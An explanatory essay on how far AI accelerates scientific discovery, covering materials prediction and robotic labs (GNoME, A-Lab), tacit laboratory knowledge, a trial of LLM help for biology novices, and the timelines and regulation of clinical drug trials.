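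In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that appeared to avoid many of these problems. It described a company that had introduced an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order, and followed their work from new materials to patents and products. The paper quickly became a standard citation on AI and discovery. Google DeepMind linked to it that month in the essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024).

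According to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), MIT announced on 16 May 2025, after an internal review, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn. The paper therefore provides no evidence either way on whether AI speeds up materials research.

The loss leaves a large gap because none of the surveys and publication studies compares scientists who received AI at random with scientists who did not, and none follows a material from the first idea to a product. The AlphaFold studies have better comparison groups, but they cover only one tool for one step of research. A company could fill the gap by giving AI to randomly chosen project teams first, having people who don't know which teams had AI test the resulting materials, and letting outsiders inspect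 the original records.

### From papers to discoveries

Surveys can show where scientists feel held up, and paper counts can show which fields have started to publish faster. Neither measures research productivity, because AI can increase the number of papers without adding any findings. Channing and Ghosh (2025) call this kind of mismatch a "production-progress paradox" in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*. If AI instead helps a group choose a better experiment, the group may still publish one paper a year, but a far more valuable one.

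Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't will also become harder. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) describes a field where non-users may soon be too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group, much like people who didn't use the internet by the end of the 1990s.

A better survey would follow the same laboratories for several years and ask how many hypotheses they tested, how many held up, and which ones came from AI. RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes Britain's planned national survey on the subject, but the survey's stated questions are about how researchers use AI, what helps or hinders them, and what policy can do.

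## Laboratory trials of AI, automation and tacit knowledge

Materials science can directly test whether an AI system's ideas work, which surveys and paper counts cannot do, because researchers can try to make a predicted crystal in a furnace and see whether it forms. In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on the same day. One predicted hundreds of thousands of new crystals, and the other described a robotic laboratory that had apparently made dozens of new compounds in under three weeks.

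### 2.2 million predicted crystals

The predictions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. GNoME looks for stable crystals, meaning those whose atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. In each round, a program proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates their energy. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the most promising ones, and the results become training data for the next round. After six rounds, the calculation confirmed more than 80% of the structures the network picked, up from less than 6% at the start.

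GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained stable once the new structures were also compared with each other. Before GNoME, researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals, many of them also found by computer.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, so GNoME can correctly predict real crystals. But this doesn't show how often its predictions are correct, because chemists rarely publish failed attempts. The 80% hit rate doesn't show that either, because it measures agreement with another calculation.

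In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence of predictions that were at once new, credible and useful. About 11% of the entries on the stable list contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out most uses. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. A new combination of elements in a known structure can still be valuable, but it is a smaller advance than a new type of structure.

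Their most serious objection is that GNoME's calculations ignore disorder. The calculations give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but at furnace temperatures, similar elements often mix at random over the same positions. A predicted "new" crystal may therefore be a known material in which those elements are mixed.

### The robotic laboratory

The second paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), describes A-Lab in Berkeley, California. A-Lab took its targets from a public database of predicted crystals and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's. It repeats four steps:

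1. Propose: a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of starting powders for a target crystal, and a second model suggests a temperature.
2. Make: robots weigh and mix the powders and heat them in a furnace for four hours.
3. Measure: robots grind the product and record its X-ray pattern, and software compares this with the patterns of known and predicted crystals to judge what the powder contains.
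4. Update: if the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm uses the reactions seen so far to choose better starting powders, and the robots try again.

In 17 days A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the ordered versions it was looking for. Ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns.

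The A-Lab team checked its results by hand and published an *Author Correction* in 2026. The team now stands by 36 compounds from 57 targets, calls four others inconclusive and has dropped one that had mistakenly been included in the training data. It also says that "new" meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science.

The two sides still count successes differently, because the A-Lab team accepts a partly disordered version of the target compound. The corrected result is good evidence that robots can make compounds from recipes they have chosen themselves, but not that they discovered any. A simple database search could have revealed the problem earlier. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that, within seconds, found close matches among known crystals for all 43 compounds in the original paper (the 41 and two more made with human help).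 It took more than two years to settle what A-Lab had produced in 17 days of experiments.

### How many predictions form

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases by melting the ingredients together. They used a stricter rule, counting a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 passed, ten formed disordered versions, and most of the others separated into different compounds.

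They also compared their result with earlier tests. In one, *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025), the team made seven of 16 targets in three days, though six of the seven were already known. Two other teams, one led by Gautier and the other by Narayan, calculated their own lists of stable compounds instead of taking them from a database.

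| Test | Targets tried | Target formed | Formed and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36, some partly disordered | None, according to critics |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The success rate for new compounds ranges from zero to 94%, so how well these calculations predict depends heavily on which compounds chemists apply them to. Gautier's team kept to one family of compounds that chemists understand well, which may explain its success. Narayan's team used a similar method on sulfides and selenides and made none of the compounds it tried.

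Some failures look avoidable. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely elements are to share positions in the crystal. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and about 20% or less for the three successes. Screening out compounds with high predicted disorder would have avoided many of the wasted attempts, but several compounds with almost no predicted disorder also failed to form.

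### From new to useful

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* by Juelsholt (2026) examines the compound that Microsoft chose to demonstrate MatterGen, an AI system that designs crystals with requested properties. MatterGen was supposed to produce a very hard material. Juelsholt found that the compound Microsoft's team made is essentially the same as one that chemists first reported in 1971, which was already in MatterGen's data. The older version also resists compression slightly better.

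A GNoME prediction did better in Japan. In *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, Naganuma and Kitagawa (2026) made a magnetic compound of manganese, iron, cobalt and silicon, and it had the predicted structure. They were looking for magnets without rare-earth elements, whose supply is concentrated in a few countries. They had to make the compound to learn that it stays magnetic up to 1,039 kelvin (766°C) but loses its magnetisation too easily to replace the rare-earth elements in permanent magnets.

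Two other teams have found new superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) reports that an international team used AI to narrow down a huge number of element combinations, then made two superconductors and confirmed that they worked. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (Zhao, 2026) describes an AI agent in China, ElementsClaw, that screened 2.4 million crystals in the equivalent of 28 hours on one graphics chip and picked 68,000 candidates. Researchers have made four of them, and testing the rest at one a day would take 186 years. The best of the four superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin (about −267°C), colder than the alloy in hospital scanners requires.

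None of these compounds has a reported commercial use. That is weak evidence against the approach, because new materials usually take far longer than three years to reach products. The more immediate difficulty is making the materials that computers predict. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of seven language models by the company Discovered Materials, the best model found an average of four chip materials per run that looked promising in calculations. Only one candidate across all seven models had a plausible recipe.

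### The slowest step in the loop

A-Lab spends little time proposing recipes and most of its time heating and measuring samples. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. The four-hour heating time let the robots test many recipes, but some reactions need longer. Di Gianluca and colleagues heated their best samples for a week, and Naganuma and Kitagawa heated theirs for four days. When A-Lab's staff ground up some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

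The update step helped modestly. Of the 36 targets A-Lab made, 30 came from the first recipes and six from the algorithm's revisions. Better software could improve on that, and it could also shorten the search by recognising reactions that lead nowhere. But the laboratory would still have to heat each new sample and identify it. Leeman and colleagues name automated reading of X-ray patterns as a bottleneck in identification, and better AI could remove that bottleneck, though not the need for heating.

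As Amdahl's law implies, AI speeds up some experiments far more than others. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls developing medical catheters decades ago, when designing and analysing an experiment took two working days and running it took an hour. If AI had done the thinking instantly, the work would have gone 17 times as fast. For a sample that needs two days of thinking and a week in the furnace, instant thinking would cut the total only from nine days to seven, making the work about 1.3 times as fast.

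Reported gains from automation vary just as widely. Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) review them in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. A system for growing carbon nanotubes ran experiments up to 100 times as fast as conventional methods. Their own system for making and testing electrodes was three times as fast as working by hand. To keep one slow step from cancelling these gains, they suggest replacing slow measurements with quicker ones that correlate with them. This works only if the quicker measurements have good predictive validity.

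Brown and colleagues report that a mobile robot found catalysts six times as active as its starting formulas, and that the nanotube system increased growth rates up to eightfold over its first experiments. Both gains are relative to the system's own starting point, so they show that each system learns from its experiments, but not that it beats the best material or the best human team, which would be a much harder comparison.

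Language models have recently begun to direct laboratory equipment. According to Meyer, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist took minutes to write recipes for a particular reactor that grows thin films from vapour. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, AutoLabs turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it still needs an expert involved. Most laboratory robots cannot detect errors such as a badly placed vial. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a camera and AI model that let robots check for such errors. *MatOS* (2026) mentions CRESt, which uses a similar model to diagnose faults in experiments. These tools could reduce failed runs, which matters most when each run is slow.

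### Ideas waiting for tests

Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines* describes the same imbalance across science. AI agents make it easy to generate ideas and candidate solutions, but testing them remains slow and costly, so the gap is growing in most fields. This fits the survey in which scientists reported growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

The essay's best-known example comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads genes for antibiotic resistance. Before the team published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. Starting with that idea could have saved the team years. But Penadés recognised it as correct because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory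 given only the five explanations would still have had to test at least the first.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University compared his own choices with Co-Scientist's in a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two drugs, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs would have worked no matter who chose them, both would end up on the AI's list by chance 30% of the time. The drugs also still have to be shown to work in patients.

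Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more test facilities and automated laboratories, and it has opened its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London. It accepts that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. The company benefits if its agents' ideas get tested, but that interest doesn't lead it to play down the experimental bottleneck here.

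### Skill that papers leave out

More equipment helps only if someone knows how to use it. Much of that knowledge is tacit: people learn it through practice or contact with those who have it, and never fully write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how it spreads.

In the early 1970s Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser that Canadian researchers had recently announced. The design had been published, and the builders were experienced physicists. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and even that was sometimes not enough. Successful builders did some important things without realising they mattered. For example, certain wires had to be short, and a builder whose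 layout happened to keep them short had no reason to mention it.

Collins's second case concerns sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating and published remarkably high values. Western laboratories could not match them for about 20 years. A team in Glasgow did so in 1999, after the Moscow and Glasgow groups had visited each other, as Collins describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). The technique depended on details such as the thread that held the crystal and how much grease was on the thread.

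The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists confidence that the Soviet figures were right. Without that confidence, a team that gets a poor result has to decide whether to keep practising or conclude that the original claim was wrong. Doubt and limited contact during the Cold War account for part of the 20-year delay, so not all of that time was spent trying to learn the skill.

### Novices at the bench

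AI could help with tacit knowledge by answering questions that a manual doesn't cover. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without a teacher. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading language models of the time. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

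The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favour AI slightly. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the later tasks, more of the AI group reached the step. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They did this analysis after seeing the results,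 so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both the novices and the AI. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that needed more specialised knowledge, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a skilled person's hands are doing.

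The trial is the best evidence so far on AI help at the bench, but it tested mid-2025 models on complete beginners. Experienced biologists can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, and newer models make fewer mistakes. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so many asked for help without showing the problem. However, heavier users of AI did no better, so more of the same help would probably not have changed much.

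### A lasting limit or a falling cost

The cell-growing task also suggests that people can learn some practical skills without a teacher. More than half of the novices without AI taught themselves the task from the internet, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Written and filmed instructions have improved a great deal since Collins studied lasers, and they may already replace much of the personal contact involved in learning common techniques.

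Google DeepMind expects AI agents to take this further. Scientists can now write "skills", which are often simple text files that tell an agent how to carry out a task, and share them with other laboratories. Sharing skills should work for know-how that people can put into words, but it would not have helped with the TEA laser, because the builders could not write down a detail they hadn't noticed.

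Sensors and robots could get around that problem. Brown and colleagues recommend that automated laboratories record every setting and film every step. A recording of a working laser would include the length of its wires, whether or not anyone thought it mattered, and an AI system could compare hundreds of successful and failed attempts to find the difference. An identical robot elsewhere could then repeat the procedure without an apprenticeship. But, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, an automated laboratory cannot detect a fault that none of its instruments measures. For example, a camera might show a physicist handling a thread but not how much grease was left on it.

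Collins later argued, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), that nothing in principle stops machines from acquiring bodily skills, or knowledge that people haven't bothered to explain. He thought the lasting difficulty was knowledge that comes from belonging to a community, such as a sense of which results to trust. The dispute over A-Lab is an example, since its robots handled the powders well and the trouble came from deciding what counted as a new compound.

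Tacit skill is therefore probably becoming less of an obstacle for techniques that many laboratories repeat, because they can all use one good recording or robot procedure. It is likely to remain a bottleneck for longer for new methods that have worked only a few times, because there is little to record. Brown and colleagues say that a research group needs years to build or buy its first automated laboratory, and that the group's goals will almost certainly change in the meantime. Until robots can switch to an unfamiliar experiment as easily as a graduate student can, people will carry out new methods first, and other laboratories will have to learn from them.

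## Clinical trials and regulation

A drug company still has to show that its drug works in people, however quickly laboratories learn to make and test new molecules. It first tests the drug for harm in animals. In phase 1 trials, researchers then check safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2, they test up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell it.

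### Where the years go

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, followed drug programmes through trials and review from 2011 to 2020. The table adds the usual time for finding a candidate molecule, according to the drug company Insilico Medicine (2026), and a rough figure for animal tests.

| Stage | Usual time | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | Varies widely |
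| Animal tests | About 1 year | Varies widely |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the last four rates gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 drugs that enter trials. Those four stages take a total of 10.5 years. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive of the trial company IQVIA, gives more recent totals that are somewhat lower but show no steady improvement: 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025.

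Patients are on treatment for only part of this time. A single phase 2 trial takes from several months to two years, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), but the average drug spends 3.6 years in phase 2. Companies often run more than one trial per phase and wait between them. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. The median time to recruit a trial's patients also rose, from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

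The next table separates the causes of delay.

| Stage | Biology | Logistics | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Months of dosing before slow damage shows | Making enough pure drug | Required species and length of dosing |
| Phase 1 | Days or weeks for the body to process each dose | Finding volunteers | 30-day FDA check before the first US trial, plus ethics approval |
| Phase 2 | Weeks or months for the disease to respond | Recruiting patients, opening hospital sites | Approval of each trial plan |
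| Phase 3 | Often a year or more in slow diseases | Recruiting hundreds or thousands | Size, outcome and follow-up that regulators expect |
| Review | None | Preparing data, inspecting factories | About 12 months at the FDA, or 8 for priority drugs |

Regulatory and biological causes of delay in clinical trials overlap. If a regulator asks for proof that patients live longer, for example, the trial has to follow them long enough to measure a difference in survival, and how long that takes depends partly on the disease.

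### Faster discovery and better drugs

Suppose companies spend five years discovering each drug and eight years on trials and review. They put 100 drugs a year into trials, and 10 succeed.

| | Years from start to approval | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 13 | 10 |
| Discovery takes one year | 9 | 10 |
| Success rate in trials doubles | 13 | 20 |
| Both | 9 | 20 |

Faster discovery shortens each drug's path to approval by four years but does not permanently raise the number of approvals per year. It would produce a one-time burst of 40 extra approvals as four extra years' worth of drugs reached trials early, provided that hospitals could run the additional trials. Doubling the success rate doubles the number of approvals per year without shortening each drug's path. Patients with a disease that only one company is working on might still get a treatment sooner, because the company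 would probably need fewer successive attempts to find a drug that works.

### One drug's calendar

Insilico's drug rentosertib, a real case similar to the lung project described earlier, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as the target and then to design a molecule to block it. The company had a candidate about 18 months after identifying the target, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. It began human tests about 30 months after the project started. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's setbacks, gives the usual time from target to phase 1 as three to six years, so the company saved between six months and three and a half years.

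The later stages look much more ordinary. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the dates of the first trial in patients, and AIAIAI.FYI gives those of phase 3.

| Period | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months | Phase 2a, with 12 weeks of treatment per patient |
| August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months | Gap between the two trials |
| September 2026 to October 2029 (expected) | 37 months | Phase 3, with 52 weeks of treatment per patient |

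The whole sequence takes 76 months, but each patient takes the drug for only three months in the first trial or 12 in the second. Treatment therefore requires a minimum of about 15 months, a fifth of the total. The remaining time is spent recruiting patients, analysing results, planning the larger trial and getting permission for it.

Even the 52 weeks are partly a choice, because a trial can trade time for patients. Respiratory Therapy reports that the main outcome is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. One of the existing drugs, nintedanib, reduced that decline by 125 millilitres a year in one of its phase 3 trials, according to *The Plastic Interplay between Lung Regeneration Phenomena and Fibrotic Evolution*. If the benefit builds up evenly, the difference after 12 weeks is only about 29 millilitres. The number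 of patients a trial needs follows

patients needed ∝ (variation between patients ÷ difference between groups)²

If outcomes varied as much between patients in both trials, a 12-week trial would need (52 ÷ 12)², or about 19, times as many patients as a 52-week trial. The true factor is probably smaller, because patients' outcomes have less time to diverge in 12 weeks. A 12-week trial would also miss any harm that appears after six months.

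### What rentosertib's first trial found

The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses. After 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

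The difference is large compared with nintedanib's, but the evidence for it is weak. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a 95% range from slightly below zero to about 245. It is also the best result from three doses, in a trial designed mainly to check safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the drug was tolerable, with rare side effects including liver damage and diarrhoea. The phase 3 trial, with 320 patients, will be a far better test.

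### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first widely cited count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with phase 1 results succeeded (87.5%). Only four of ten succeeded in phase 2.

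With so few drugs, the true phase 1 success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 68% and 97%. The industry's usual rate is 40 to 65%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole phase 1 advantage. The true phase 2 rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12% and 74%, a range that runs from poor to excellent.

Selection may explain part of the phase 1 advantage. The sample includes existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and earlier trials had often shown that such drugs were safe. About half of the trials were for cancer treatments. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies differ widely in what they call "AI-discovered" and that they reported many of the results themselves. A start-up with one main drug also has a strong reason to declare phase 1 a success and continue development.

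A newer comparison deals with some of these problems. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares programmes in which IQVIA had verified the use of AI with programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase 1, a much higher share than in the comparison group. Phase 2 success rates were about the same in both groups, and too few AI programmes had finished phase 3 to judge. If AI had only helped weak drugs pass phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2, so the similar rate is mildly encouraging. However, the set of AI programmes is small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

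*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that the models may not capture. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are rarer. On that view, the choice of projects explains the phase 1 record at least as much as the software does.

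If the phase 1 success rate really did rise from 52% to 87.5% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that reach approval would rise from 7.9% to about 13%. ProMarket reports that the Boston Consulting Group likewise concluded that the net effect was positive but modest. More drugs would also need phase 2 trials, about 88 of every 100 entering trials instead of 52, and most would still fail there.

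Data on later phases are accumulating slowly. IntuitionLabs (2026) describes an analysis, presented at a cancer conference that year, of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. The older count included ten drugs with phase 2 results, which shows how much these figures depend on what counts as an AI drug.

### The first late-stage results

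As of 18 November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the start-up Nimbus discovered and Takeda now owns. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, a rival pill, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

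Zasocitinib is strong evidence that computation can help chemists design a better molecule, but much weaker evidence that AI can find new biology. Sotyktu already acts on the same protein, TYK2, so companies knew that blocking it helped. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this quick success will have taken about seven years to reach a regulatory decision.

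The next large tests follow the same approach. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody against TSLP, the asthma protein that tezepelumab already blocks. The company is running two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Rentosertib is a more revealing test because its target was new to the disease it is meant to treat.

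Several AI-discovered drugs have failed or stalled. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the candidate did not get beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that its approach would not work well. These cases show that a drug can look promising computationally and still not work well in patients, but they are too few to show that AI-discovered drugs do worse than others, since most drugs fail.

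### How Covid-19 vaccines arrived so quickly

Covid-19 vaccines are the best example of how far money and urgency can reduce delays. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March, and Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in July. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and the United States followed on 11 December, eleven months after the genome appeared. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s.

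Companies saved time by overlapping steps they usually take in order. Pfizer ran its phases as parts of one continuous trial, and regulators examined data as they arrived. The US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies usually wait to build a factory because they would lose a fortune if the drug failed, but here the government took on that risk. Governments could do the same for other drugs, but it would cost far more per success. If one drug in 13 succeeds, building every factory before phase 1 would waste 12 of every 13 factories.

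Researchers also knew from earlier work on the related viruses SARS and MERS which protein to target and how to stabilise it, and companies had spent years developing mRNA technology. The 11 months therefore exclude most of the discovery work.

The speed of infection mattered just as much, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough people fall ill to reveal a difference. Polack and colleagues (2020) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Pfizer's trial, with about 44,000 participants, recorded 162 cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The trial needed an average of only about six and a half weeks of counted follow-up per person because placebo recipients were catching the disease at a rate of about 7% a year. At a tenth of that rate, it would have needed about 15 months.

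Some trials take a long time because the disease develops slowly, which governments cannot change. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds may need to run for a decade before enough of the placebo group falls ill to show whether the drug works. Better blood tests might reveal the disease earlier, but researchers would first have to show that drugs that improve the test result also protect memory.

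Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient in March 2020 and announced by mid-June that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. To recruit patients, it used short forms and ordinary hospitals across the country. Other trials could copy this approach more easily than they could match the speed of the results, because RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days and a trial in a slow disease would have to wait longer for outcomes.

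### Research that long trials discourage

Long trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so each year of trials and review leaves one less year to sell the drug before competitors can copy it. If trials and review take 15 years, the company has five years left. US law can restore up to five years of the lost time, which only partly makes up for a very long trial.

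The economists Budish, Roin and Williams looked for this effect in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). They studied cancer because the length of a trial depends on the stage of the disease. Patients with advanced cancer die sooner, so a trial can show within a year or two that a drug prolongs their lives, while a trial in early cancer may take a decade. Companies ran far more trials on cancers with short survival times, even though many more years of life may be at stake in early disease.

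Two further comparisons weaken one possible explanation for this pattern, that early cancers need new drugs less because surgery often cures them. First, research on blood cancers was not skewed in the same way towards patients with short survival. For those cancers, regulators have long accepted surrogate outcomes, such as a fall in the number of cancerous cells, which appear long before any change in survival. Second, publicly funded trials were less skewed than private ones, as we would expect if patents and impatient investors were part of the cause.

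Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The number depends heavily on how productive that research would have been, which nobody can observe. The direction of the effect is more certain. If AI gives a company more candidates than it can test, the company has good reason to choose those with short trials, so research on prevention could fall further behind.

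### Changes to the rules

Regulators have begun to accept AI in drug applications, mostly as a way to collect and analyse evidence. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance asking companies to show that a model is credible for its particular use. The guidance excludes drug discovery, since the molecule is tested later however the company found it. In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency and the FDA agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development. Both agencies have also approved the use of an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. More consistent scores can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. None of these measures lets a company replace a trial with a model's prediction that its drug works.

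Requirements for animal tests have loosened. A 2022 US law removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make such tests the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. Britain published a strategy for replacing animal experiments in November 2025. EU law already requires researchers to use a suitable alternative where one exists. Dropping these tests would save at most the year or so they take. The benefit would be larger if human cells or computer models predicted harm better than animals do, but regulators will need results from many drugs to find out whether they do.

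Regulators are also changing how they review trials and drugs. British rules in force since April 2026 combine regulatory and ethics review in one application. The EU moved all its trials to a single application system by January 2025, and the European Commission proposed shorter deadlines in December 2025. In the United States, the FDA introduced vouchers in 2025, promising some companies a review in one or two months. Even an instant review would shorten a ten-year development process by little more than a year.

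In early 2026 the FDA's leaders also announced that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval instead of two. This probably saves more money than time, because companies often run the two trials side by side, as Generate is doing. It also makes a useless drug more likely to pass by chance. Under the usual statistical standard, such a drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both of two.

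### Speed and safety

Supporters of faster drug regulation point out that if a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, an unnecessary year of delay causes as many deaths as a serious safety failure, though the people who die waiting are much harder to identify. Better drugs would also shorten testing because, as Amodei argues, large effects can be detected in smaller trials.

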